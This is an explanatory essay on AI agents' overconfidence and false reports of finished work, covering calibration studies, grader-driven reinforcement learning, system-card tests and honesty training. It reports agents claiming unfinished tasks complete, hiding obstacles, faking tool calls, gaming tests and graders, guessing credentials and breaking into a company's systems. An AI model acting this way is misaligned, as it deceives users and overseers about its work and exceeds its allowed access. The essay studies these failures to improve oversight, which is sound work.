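The estimates made during the work became more cautious but not much more informative. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate fell from 67% a quarter of the way through to 47% at three quarters, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 58% to 17%. But confidence fell by similar amounts on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed, and Claude's fell slightly more on the successes. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates did become somewhat more informative, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

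Claude's final average estimate of 17% was below its true success rate of 27%, so the abstract's claim that "all results exhibit agentic overconfidence" is wrong. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate was closest to its true success rate at the three-quarter mark, where the gap was 12 points, but its estimates there barely distinguished good work from bad (AUROC 0.53).

### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

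Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the gap by 13 to 15 points for each model. On one task, a patch that turned out to fail added a missing identifier to the list of fields that a library catalogue retrieves. The ordinary reviewer called the change consistent with the existing code and gave it an 85% chance of working. The reviewer told to look for bugs traced the data further, noticed that a later function would drop the new field, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

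This instruction could make the reviewer better at spotting faulty patches, or it could just lower the reviewer's estimates of success for all patches, which also improves calibration when most patches fail. To distinguish these, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell for good and bad patches.

GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 11 points for good patches and 12 for bad ones, so the reviewer became more pessimistic about both almost equally. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell by 8 points for good patches and 16 for bad ones, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell by 5 and 18. The larger drops for bad patches suggest that Claude and Gemini found real faults, but neither difference is statistically significant.

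If bug-hunting only makes a reviewer more pessimistic, Platt scaling is a simpler correction that works better. It fits a curve that converts an agent's stated probabilities into the success rates that went with them in past results. Applied to GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews, it reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.01, while bug-hunting reviews had an ECE of 0.30. However, a correction can bring the ECE near zero by giving almost every patch about a 35% chance of success, which is accurate on average but does not identify the bad patches.

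The bug-hunting review cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary one. That is cheap if it finds a fault like the dropped field. Even the bug-hunting reviewers' estimates were 20 to 40 points too high.

A second opinion from another company's model may not help much either. Before the work, all three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would pass or fail, but only 13% of these agreements were correct. With bug-hunting, they agreed in 44% of cases, and 38% of these agreements were correct.

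### Deciding whether to release

Suppose a good release without human review is worth 1 unit to the shop, and a bad one costs 2. If the chance of a good release is *p*, the expected value is

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 2 = 3*p* − 2.

The expected value is positive only when *p* is above two thirds. At GPT-5.2-Codex's estimate of 73%, it is +0.19, so the shop should release. At the true rate of 35%, it is −0.95. Over 100 releases, the shop would expect to gain 19 units but would lose 95.

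Kaddour and colleagues' results show that the engineer could not avoid this by releasing only the patches with estimates of at least 70%. The three models produced about 84 good patches and 216 bad ones. In ordinary reviews, 72% of the bad patches, or about 156, passed this cut-off. Even if all 84 good patches also passed, only 35% of the released patches would be good. With bug-hunting, 45% of the bad patches passed, so at most 46% of the released patches would be good, which is still well below two thirds.

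An overconfident estimate can still lead to the right decision when the stakes are high enough. The average bug-hunting estimate for GPT-5.2-Codex was 61%, below the break-even point of two thirds, so the shop would correctly hold its releases. But if the shop lost only 1 unit from a bad release, the break-even point would be 50%, and the shop would wrongly release based on the same estimate.

These losses depend on a 35% success rate, which comes from difficult tasks done by a model that OpenAI has since replaced. A routine release by a current agent should succeed far more often. The shop still needs to calculate its own success rate from its records, because the agent's estimate is unreliable.

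### How confidence changes with experience

Kaddour and colleagues asked a second agent to judge the work. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) instead asked models to judge their own work.

Barkan and colleagues' first experiment used 1,140 short Python tasks. Each model estimated its chance of solving a task before trying it, after being warned that failing it later would have serious consequences. All the models overestimated their success rate, though most could tell easy tasks from hard ones better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the experiment found no such trend among the GPT and Llama models. The researchers had to switch off the models' hidden reasoning in this experiment, because a model could otherwise solve the problem before predicting whether it could.

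The second experiment offered each model nine contracts in a row. The model could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 for a correct program and losing $1 for an incorrect one. The models could solve half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The model received the results of its earlier contracts and an instruction to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

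Every model continued to predict a success rate above 50%, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made roughly zero profit. Sonnet 3.5's ranking of the tasks, measured by AUROC, was already better than chance and did not improve. It made money once it stopped accepting the tasks it ranked near the bottom.

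In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, an easier benchmark than SWE-bench Pro. After each tool call, such as running a command, the model estimated its chance of eventually solving the problem. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) also recommends tracking this probability, because there are many valid ways to do a long task and it is often unclear whether a single step is "correct".

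All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each problem. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on the problems they would solve, which at first improved their AUROC. Later, their confidence also gradually rose on the problems they would fail, and their AUROC fell below its starting point. For several of them, AUROC recovered when Barkan and colleagues asked for a final estimate after the models had submitted their answer. Models with hidden reasoning did no better than those without it.

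Confidence rose during the work in Barkan and colleagues' experiment but fell in Kaddour and colleagues'. The studies used different models and tasks, but their questions may also have contributed to the difference. Kaddour and colleagues told a separate estimator to consider whether the working agent showed "signs of confusion", which invites doubt. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent only for its chance of success. In both studies, Claude models distinguished successes from failures less well late in the work than early on.

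*Last Step Matters* (2026) found a similar weakness in long tasks. Halfway through, agents were on average 77% confident of success, but only 31% of the tasks succeeded. The researchers asked one of the models for its estimate in three ways: alongside each tool call, in the text just before the call, and in a separate request. All three predicted failure poorly until close to the end of the task. The agent's stated confidence is therefore of little help to a supervisor who wants to stop a failing job early.

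### Whether the number reflects what the model acts on

A sceptic could object that "73%" is just plausible text. The model may have no such probability internally, or it may have a more accurate one that it acts on but doesn't report.

The contract experiment offers some evidence against this. If stated probabilities guide decisions, a model should accept contracts when its stated probability of success is above some cut-off and decline the rest. Barkan and colleagues looked for the best cut-off for each model at each level of accumulated profit, and found that these cut-offs accounted for nearly all the decisions. The choices were also consistent with preferring more money and disliking risk. They conclude that the models decided fairly rationally based on estimates that were too high.

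This is weaker support than it appears, because each model gave its probability and then its decision in the same reply. A model that has just written "90%" is likely to write "YES" next simply because that is consistent with the number. A better test would ask for the decision in one session and the probability in another.

The cut-offs also have two possible explanations. Suppose a model accepts an even bet only when it states at least an 80% chance of success. It may believe the 80% and strongly dislike losing, as Barkan and colleagues assume. Or it may say "80%" but act as though the chance were 50%. It would accept the same contracts either way. The second explanation fits Sonnet 3.5 rather well, since that model declined many more contracts while lowering its stated probabilities only a little.

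An experimenter could test whether a model acts on its stated confidence by offering it a choice between a contract that pays a prize if the work succeeds and a lottery with a known chance of winning the same prize. A model that gives the contract an 80% chance of success but prefers a lottery with a 60% chance is not acting on its stated number. Dislike of risk cannot explain the choice, because both options risk the same amount.

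The objection makes little difference to an engineer who uses the number to decide on a release, because a stated 73% leads to the same loss whether it reflects a mistaken belief or no belief at all. It matters more to someone who wants to fix the problem. A model that already acts on a better estimate than it states might report that estimate if people asked differently, but a model without a better estimate needs more evidence or more training.

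### Estimates of running time

Agents can be overconfident that their work will succeed, but they tend to overestimate how long it will take, often by a wide margin. In one experiment, agents estimated how many minutes they would need to rebuild programs from compiled copies and documentation, then did the work. Codex with GPT-5.5 estimated 72 minutes on average and took 17.5. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 estimated 99 and took 85.

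Claude's estimates look much better mostly because of luck. Both agents guessed about an hour and a half for almost everything, and Claude's runs lasted about that long. When a task took ten times as long as another, Claude's estimate was only about 1.7 times as high and Codex's about 1.5 times. The agents had a rough idea of how long such tasks usually take but very little idea of which ones would take longer, just as forecasts of success can be right on average and still have a poor AUROC.

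Newer models made the same mistake on a broader set of tasks. On the tasks they completed successfully, Claude Fable 5 overestimated its running time by a factor of 3.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of 9.9.

The agents did much better when they estimated afterwards how long they had worked. With access to a clock, they were almost always right. Without one, they could still use the timestamps in their command output, and removing these roughly doubled the errors. Agents can therefore report accurately on their own work when they have the necessary information, but they rarely have it when predicting whether a patch will pass tests they have not seen.

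### Results from newer models

The models in Kaddour and colleagues' and Barkan and colleagues' experiments are now at least a generation old, and the later evidence is mixed. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) asked models to predict their success on two sets of command-line tasks before starting, and all of them were overconfident. On the easier set, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, while the much smaller Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B overestimated theirs by 22 and 38 points. On the harder set, the models lowered their predictions too little, so each gap grew by 2 or 3 points.

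GLM-5.2's gap is much smaller than those in Kaddour and colleagues' results, but it isn't necessarily better at predicting which tasks it will solve. An agent that always answers 95% has a gap of 60 points if it solves 35% of its tasks and 5 points if it solves 90%. Gaps will therefore shrink as models solve more tasks, even if their estimates never change. AUROC is a better measure of progress because a constant answer always scores 0.5.

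The program-rebuilding experiment also asked agents to rate their finished work from 0 to 100, which the experimenters compared with the share of hidden tests it passed. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rated their work about 20% too high on average. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes rated work in the mid-90s that scored below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually rated its work too low, typically by more than 10%. This may be a real change, or it may come from how the experimenters asked. They asked Opus 4.8 for its score as part of the task but asked Opus 5 in a separate message afterwards, and "How well did you do?" can sound like a hint that something went wrong. On the source code of the programming language PHP, however, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both guessed about 70, when the real scores were 7 and 14.5 respectively.

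Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes an "overconfidence" test in which a user asks for the exact command to run a tool that the model did not see in training. In one version, the model cannot look up the answer and should admit that it does not know. Mythos 5 did this every time. In the other version, the user passes on a teammate's example that contains a subtle mistake, and the model should check it with the tools provided. Mythos 5 did worse on this version than the older Claude Opus 4.8 because it was more likely to run the faulty command and then correct itself, while Opus 4.8 tended to read the documentation first.

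This test measures how careful the model is, since the model never states a probability. Running a command to see whether it works is often sensible, but on a production database the first attempt may do the damage. Anthropic calls the tests in this group "toy" evaluations and warns that they are short, while these failures are most likely in long sessions.

Mythos 5 was also more likely than Opus 4.8 to answer when it lacked what it needed. On Anthropic's missing-tool prompts, it avoided inventing a result 87% of the time, compared with 95% for Opus 4.8. Mythos 5.1 continues this trend. According to Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. But it is also less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it has finished a task.

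### Recalibrating from the record of a run

Platt scaling adjusts stated probabilities but keeps the agent's jobs ranked in the same order, so it cannot improve AUROC. If an agent gives two releases a 90% chance of success each, Platt scaling gives both the same new probability. Telling them apart requires other information, such as whether a release went through at the first attempt or took six retries and two changes of plan.

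*Agentic Confidence Calibration* uses this kind of information. Its method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, extracts features such as unstable decisions and sudden changes in confidence from the whole record of a run. A simple statistical model then uses these features to estimate the chance of success. The method improved both calibration and discrimination across eight benchmarks. A general version also achieved the lowest ECE on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that were not used to build it, so a company may not always need to build a new model for each new kind of work.

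The corrected probability can also control what the agent does next. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) describes a gate that estimates the chance of success before each action. The agent goes ahead if the estimate is high enough and otherwise has to plan again. After a set number of attempts, the gate stops the agent and returns the work with a low-confidence flag.

Such methods learn from past runs labelled as successes or failures, so they can predict only what the labels record. The gate counts code as successful if it runs without raising an error. By that standard, the shop's release to three servers succeeded because the release command finished with exit code 0, even though web-3 was still running the old version.

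## Why training may produce confident false reports, and what retraining has changed

Reinforcement learning has the same limit as methods that learn from labelled runs, because the model learns from a score and the score covers only what the grader checked. This is the starting point of the main explanation for agents' false reports, which has four steps:

1. The grader often sees the agent's report, or a few signs of success, and not the state of the system.
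2. Training strengthens whatever the grader rewards.
3. On a hard task, writing a convincing report takes much less effort than doing the work.
4. The habit carries over from training to real use.

Suppose a developer trains an agent on releases like the online shop's, and a grader reads only the final reports. In one attempt, the agent sends out version 4.2.0, sees exit code 0 and reports that all three servers are live. In another, it queries each server, finds web-3 still on the old version and reports that. The grader gives the first report 1 point and the second half a point, because the second describes an unfinished job. Over thousands of attempts, the agent learns to skip the check. This can happen even if nobody wants false reports and the agent has no intention to deceive.

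### Evidence for each step

In its 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that models may learn to be overconfident, cheat or trick fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward. It gave the example of o3, which sometimes claimed to have taken actions it had not, as Transluce had also found. OpenAI's opinion carries weight because it has o3's training records. But the card's discussion of deception reports no experiment connecting a particular grader to a particular false claim, and it also names deceptive text in the pretraining data as a possible source. Smyth and colleagues therefore slightly overstate OpenAI's position when they write that the company attributes o3's false claims to its graders.

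Some graders run hidden tests on the agent's code, so claiming that a feature works is not enough to pass. But these graders usually ignore the report, so an agent that passes the tests gets the same score whether or not it describes its work accurately. A grader that also reads the transcript could check the report against what the agent did, unless the agent tampers with the transcript. Smyth and colleagues cite an incident in which agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. The evaluation organization METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

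Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested the second step in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025). They trained small models on reading questions and programming problems, using rewards based on human preferences, and then gave people a few minutes to judge the answers. After training, people approved more of the answers, but the answers were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. The incorrect programs also became harder to read and better at passing the simple tests that evaluators wrote, although nobody had instructed the models to mislead. Because the experiment used hurried human judges and single answers, it shows that this pressure exists but not how strong it is in the training of current agents.

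Anthropic found a related effect while training a version of Mythos 5. Its researchers used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns a model's internal activity into short written descriptions. In some coding tasks, these descriptions often mentioned a grader, although the model's visible text almost never did. The descriptions mentioned a grader more often as training went on. Most of these mentions referred only to the grader's existence, but a smaller number suggested that the model was considering how to satisfy it.

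The researchers then suppressed the internal patterns associated with graders. The model became less likely to present minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct or declare that it had followed the user's instructions. Its reward also fell, which suggests that training had reinforced these habits. They are mostly stylistic, and the model's solutions changed little. Anthropic saw no sign of serious harm to the model's behaviour, and it warns that the final Mythos 5 may differ from the version it studied. Even so, a model rewarded for declaring its diligence is under the sort of pressure described in the grader argument.

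For the third step, Smyth and colleagues point out that harder work takes more effort, while claiming to have done it still takes little. They cite METR's finding that agents cheat most on its hardest tasks. This fits the argument but could also have another explanation, because hard tasks give agents more opportunities to make honest mistakes.

The fourth step has the most mixed evidence. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), cited by Smyth and colleagues, found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training also misbehaved in unrelated ways. Ordinary safety training removed the misbehaviour in chat-like tests but not when the models worked as agents. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives an example from a commercial model, in which some computer-use training tasks had rewarded guessing passwords and other credentials, and the habit generalized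 beyond those tasks.

However, Anthropic found few internal mentions of graders when its staff used the model for real work. The presentation habits also became less common when researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use. Some of what an agent learns from a grader may therefore not affect its behavior outside training. But users still receive false reports in everyday work, so either some of the habit persists in real use or the reports have another cause.

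### When guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a simpler argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. It works even when the grader has a perfect answer key. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A model that is right with probability *p* expects to score

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

if it answers, and 0 if it doesn't. Guessing pays whenever *p* is above zero, so a model that wants points should answer with confidence even when it has a 1% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues found that most of the popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting ignorance. One of these is SWE-bench, the original version of the coding benchmarks on which models overestimated their success.

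They propose taking points away for errors. The instructions name a confidence threshold *t*, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Multiplying the expected score by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. The expected score for answering is therefore positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, for example, an error loses 3 points. Answering with 80% confidence gives an expected score of 0.2 points, and answering with 70% confidence gives −0.2.

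This argument also applies to an agent that hasn't checked something. If "all three servers are live" scores 1 when true, and "I haven't confirmed web-3" scores the same as being wrong, the agent scores best by always claiming success and has little reason to express doubt. Under the threshold rule, a model learns when to make a claim, but it isn't rewarded for giving an accurate percentage. A reward based on the Brier score would encourage accurate percentages. If the true chance of success is *p* and the agent states *x*, the expected squared error is (*x* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *x* equals *p*.

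An agent's situation differs from an exam in three ways. First, an agent can usually look up the answer, so guessing and staying silent are seldom its only options. A single command would settle the question about web-3. Whether the agent runs it depends on whether the reward makes the extra step worthwhile.

Another difference is that an exam grader knows the right answer, while someone grading a deployment may not. Let *q* be the chance that the grader catches a false claim of success, *c* the penalty if it does, and *a* the score for honestly admitting failure. A false claim that escapes detection scores 1, so on average false claims earn (1 − *q*) − *qc*. Honesty pays better only when

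*q* > (1 − *a*)/(1 + *c*).

With no penalty for false claims and no credit for honesty, *q*, the share of false claims that graders catch, would have to be above 1 for honesty to score better, which is impossible. A penalty of 3 points lowers the requirement to one false claim in four, and adding half a point for an honest admission lowers it to one in eight. Developers can therefore make up for weak graders by punishing false claims more heavily or by rewarding admissions, as long as the graders catch some false claims.

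Kalai and colleagues' argument is about uncertainty, but many overclaims involve none. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one proof out of 240 and claimed to have read them all. It was not guessing, because its transcript showed what it had opened. Rewards for guessing can explain why an agent writes "the tests should pass" with too much confidence. They can explain a false account of the agent's own actions only if a grader also fails to notice the falsehood or the agent loses track of what it did.

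### Greenblatt's "apparent-success-seeking"

In April 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt applied the grader argument to agents he used every day. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he describes models that oversell their work, play down problems and stop before finishing. He calls this "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that the agent tries to appear successful, possibly at the expense of doing the task well. He thinks the main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning.

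Greenblatt suspects that the false reports come from a jumble of habits that scored well in training, combined with motivated reasoning and confabulation. He does not think the models are pursuing a secret plan.

Greenblatt asked an agent to set up some development machines with an existing script. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent reported that the job was done. He found the problem when he tried to use the machines. When he asked about it, the agent already knew that the script had failed.

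Greenblatt also asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while waiting for a slow operation. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed. In its report, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. Until Greenblatt asked directly, the agent did not admit that it had not done the conversion.

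Greenblatt tried to stop Opus 4.5 from quitting early by making it write a statement that it had thoroughly completed the task and a checklist. It sometimes wrote the statement when it had not. He calls this "clearly a lie", although he says elsewhere in the essay that he has not seen Anthropic's models lie in an obviously intentional way.

Greenblatt's evidence is mostly his own experience with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 and what other users told him. He gives few numbers, though he estimates that Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time on some types of task. He often gives agents very hard research tasks and lets them run unsupervised for a long time, which, as he acknowledges, probably makes the problems more common and easier to see than in ordinary programming. His examples help show how the failures happen, but they can't establish how often an engineer asking for a routine release will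 run into them.

He also forecast a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and a 45% chance that it would be virtually gone. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling. He thought similar problems would very likely persist in work where human experts often disagree and no program can check the answer.

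The forecasts run until April 2027. They will be difficult to score because they concern tasks that are as hard for future models as Greenblatt's were for Opus 4.6. If a new model reports honestly on the asynchronous conversion, it may have become more honest, or the conversion may only have become easy for it.

### Other explanations

An agent could also write a false report because it isn't capable enough to notice a mistake, or because it has lost the relevant information. Another possibility is **goal misgeneralization**, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but differs from it later. For example, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end.

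Smyth and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen with reports. If the training tasks are easy enough, an agent always does the work it reports, so its scores don't distinguish finishing a task from claiming to have finished it. The difference appears only when a user gives it a long or tedious job.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Apparent-success-seeking | False reports are most common where graders have trouble checking, and the agent often gives the true answer if asked directly |
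| Limited capability | Stronger models misreport less on the same task, and a direct question doesn't help |
| Lost context | False reports follow cut-off output or a summarized conversation, and restoring the full record fixes them |
| Goal misgeneralization | False reports are rare in training and appear when work becomes more costly than it was there |

Limited capability surely explains some state errors, such as misunderstanding what a database command does. It explains the file reviews in OverclaimBench less well, because it takes little skill to tell that a file is unopened. Smyth and colleagues also found that, among incomplete reviews, the stronger models in the Claude and GPT families gave misleading reports about as often as the weaker ones.

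The answers Greenblatt got to direct questions are also evidence against limited capability and lost context as explanations. When he asked an agent whether it had followed all its instructions, it typically said immediately that it had not. In another case, an agent showed him a sample from a dataset without mentioning that the dataset's questions gave away part of their answers. It noticed the flaw as soon as he asked whether there were any issues.

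However, asking an agent whether it finished may itself hint that it did not. Greenblatt mentions that he once asked an agent to look for issues, and it kept asking him where the issue was when there was none. A proper test would ask both agents that had finished their work and agents that had not. If both often answered "no, I didn't finish", the answer would be weak evidence of what the agent knew when it wrote its report.

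The amount of context used plays some part. Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before its context window filled up. Opus 4.6, which has a million-token window, tended to start doing this at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. Greenblatt suggests that training may have penalized long runs or failed those that ran out of context. If so, the agent learned to wrap up early, and the pattern is a result of training rather than of missing information.

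Anthropic describes a similar case with Mythos 5. A user asked it to search a collection of papers exhaustively, but it made one search, declared that no relevant papers existed and stopped. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions referred to an exhausted token budget, although the model had 2.43 million tokens left. The descriptions are sometimes unreliable, so this is only a clue. If they are right in this case, the model stopped because it wrongly believed it had run out of tokens, and then reported a conclusion that its single search could not support.

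Separating goal misgeneralization from the grader argument requires training records. If false reports earned high scores in training, the graders were at fault, and if false reports never came up, the agent must have generalized badly. Outsiders rarely see these records, but one of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 uses transcripts from earlier training runs in which the model misled the user in its final summary. False summaries therefore occurred in training, which rules out, for those models, the version of goal misgeneralization in which they never came up. Anthropic doesn't say what scores the summaries received, so the transcripts do not show that graders rewarded them.

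The remedy also depends on the explanation. Developers who think grading is the cause should let graders inspect the system, while those who suspect goal misgeneralization should add long, tedious training tasks that an agent is likely to stop early. Doing both is sensible, since several causes probably contribute.

### Training on impossible tasks

OpenAI changed GPT-5's training by giving the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarding it for admitting that it could not complete them. Some were coding tasks that were far too large or required network or hardware access the model did not have. In others, OpenAI disabled a tool such as a web browser, made it return errors, or removed something the request depended on.

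The card compares the reasoning version of GPT-5 with o3 on tests of similar situations.

| Test | Deceptive answers, o3 | Deceptive answers, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

These are large improvements. In the coding test, GPT-5 was less deceptive than o3 for 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle. But OpenAI also changed many other things between the two models, and the card doesn't compare GPT-5 with a version trained without this step, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from this training.

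The improvement was also much smaller on AbstentionBench, a set of unanswerable or badly posed questions developed outside OpenAI. GPT-5 recognized 53% of the questions it should decline, up from 44% for o3. Its misses fell by about a sixth, while deception about missing images fell by nine tenths. OpenAI had trained the model on requests with missing content, which closely resemble the missing-image test. The difference suggests that the model learned to handle missing content better than it learned to admit ignorance in general.

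OpenAI also used a monitor to check the models' reasoning for deception in a representative set of real conversations. It flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's, though some of the flags were wrong and some of the deception was minor. The rate could fall without any drop in deception if the newer model's reasoning had become less revealing. That is probably not what happened here, because OpenAI later found that GPT-5's reasoning was, on average, easier to monitor than o3's.

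### Rewarding a separate confession

OpenAI has also tried scoring honesty separately, a method described in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025). After answering, the model is asked for a "confession", an account of whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. The grader scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing the model admits there can lower the score for its answer.

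In the shop example, the agent might still earn full marks for claiming that all three servers were live, and could then earn more by confessing that it had not checked any of them. The method relies on the truth being easier to tell than a consistent cover story. It also needs a grader that can recognize an honest confession, so weak graders can still be a problem.

Joglekar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model both broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This figure can be low even if many violations go unconfessed, because it also depends on how often the model breaks its instructions. For example, a model that broke its instructions in 10% of cases and failed to confess 44% of those violations would also score 4.4%. According to the paper, the model often confessed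 honestly, and training improved this modestly.

A confession can't reveal a problem the agent doesn't know about, such as a full disk on a server it never queried. It also leaves the original report unchanged. An engineer benefits only if the harness shows them the confession or uses it to stop the release.

Anthropic found that its models behaved similarly without a special confession stage. It gave them problems on its internal systems and made the answers easy to leak. Models that had seen a leaked answer usually admitted it when asked in a follow-up message. They were less likely to mention using the answer in their final explanation if the instructions called this "cheating". Mythos 5 failed to report leaks about a quarter of the time even when explicitly instructed to do so. A developer who writes "never cheat" into an agent's instructions may therefore make the agent less likely to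 disclose cheating when it does cheat.

### Anthropic's tests of diligence

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes a test called **code summary honesty**. It uses those earlier training transcripts, which show clear signs of failure in a coding job, such as failing tests, missing features or design decisions that nobody approved. The tested model receives the transcript as though the work were its own, followed by a request to summarize the work or describe the change for reviewers. The request is sometimes neutral and sometimes flattering, as in "Looks like you did a great job!" The model fails if it doesn't mention the problems.

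Earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did so far less often, and Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 but much better than the other Claude models in the comparison. Anthropic chose transcripts that had already produced a misleading summary, so the rates overstate how often these models, including the older ones, would mislead an ordinary user. The test also has the model summarize work it did not do. Reporting failures in that work may be easier than stopping to admit failure in the middle of its own job.

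In another test, the model analyses a dataset with existing code, and either the data or the code contains a planted flaw. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 both noticed the flaw every time, but Mythos 5 was less direct about what it had found. In one example, 2 of 42 user records had no age, and the code counted both users as age 0. Opus 4.8 corrected the calculation, explained why and told the user how to undo the change. Mythos 5 kept the zeros, called them a "convention" and noted that they pulled the average down.

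Mythos 5's answer was honest, and some users would prefer an agent that leaves their code alone. But a hurried reader is more likely to miss a distortion when the report calls it a convention. Both answers would get full marks if they were scored only on whether the model mentioned the flaw.

Anthropic also tests for lazy investigation by asking seemingly easy questions about code that require following function calls through several files. A model that guesses from the names of variables gets them wrong. Mythos 5 missed one question, about the same as Opus 4.8. Both scores are so close to perfect that this test can hardly show whether later models are better.

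Later cards show mixed progress. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. Mythos 5.1 makes fewer false completion claims than Mythos 5, but it scored lower for honesty on the MASK benchmark, at 85% compared with 91% for Mythos 5 and 95% for Opus 5. Reducing false completion claims evidently doesn't reduce every form of dishonesty, and other forms may even increase.

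After Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also audited its computer-use training tasks and found that about half either rewarded some form of cheating or left an easy opportunity for it. It temporarily removed these tasks from future training. Older models had been unable to find some of the loopholes, so some tasks became unsafe only with newer models. This supports the first two steps of the grader argument and suggests that developers will have to repeat such audits as models improve.

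### Unmentioned obstacles in GPT-6.2

OpenAI's latest models show that progress can reverse. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception".

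These failures are omissions, and they come more than a year after OpenAI began rewarding models for admitting that a task was impossible. OpenAI substantially reduced them by adding instructions to its Codex harness, but such instructions may not be enough on their own. Guo and colleagues found only limited reductions when they told older models to report problems, and the models still hid at least a quarter of their failures.

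OpenAI's fix also helps only people who use the models through Codex. A company that runs the same models in its own harness will have to write similar instructions and test whether they work. It would be more reassuring if the models mentioned obstacles without being told, because instructions can drop out of the context window in a long session.

The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will value, which may not be what the user wanted. This is what we would expect if the grader argument is right, but it is one writer's impression and does not show how OpenAI trained the model.

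### Why developers' tests and outside tests disagree

OpenAI's tests showed large gains with GPT-5. A year later, Smyth and colleagues found that three GPT-5.6 models misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench and explicitly claimed full coverage in 48.4%. Both results can be right because the tests measure different things.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to respond to obstacles such as an error code or a missing image. In OverclaimBench, nothing is broken and the agent could open every file, but it stops early, and there is no error message to prompt an admission. A model can learn to report a broken tool without learning to report that it skipped the last 85 files.

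The percentages also cover different sets of work. The 93.6% covers only incomplete reviews, while 68% of all 300 reviews by these models were misleading. OpenAI's 2.1% covers all kinds of conversation, most of which involve no long review. If 3% of a model's work resembled OverclaimBench and 68% of those reports were misleading, they would make up only about 2% of its work overall. A user who mostly asks for long code reviews would get misleading reports far more often than that average suggests.

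Small changes in the wording of instructions can matter as much as the choice of task. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 behaved deceptively 3.4% of the time in a test of log falsification when the instructions simply gave it a goal. The rate rose to 21% when the instructions added that this was its only goal and nothing else mattered. In 48% of samples, the model reasoned about how the test would be graded. Good behaviour in a test may therefore partly reflect what the model expects a grader to want, which is another reason to compare test results with records of real use.

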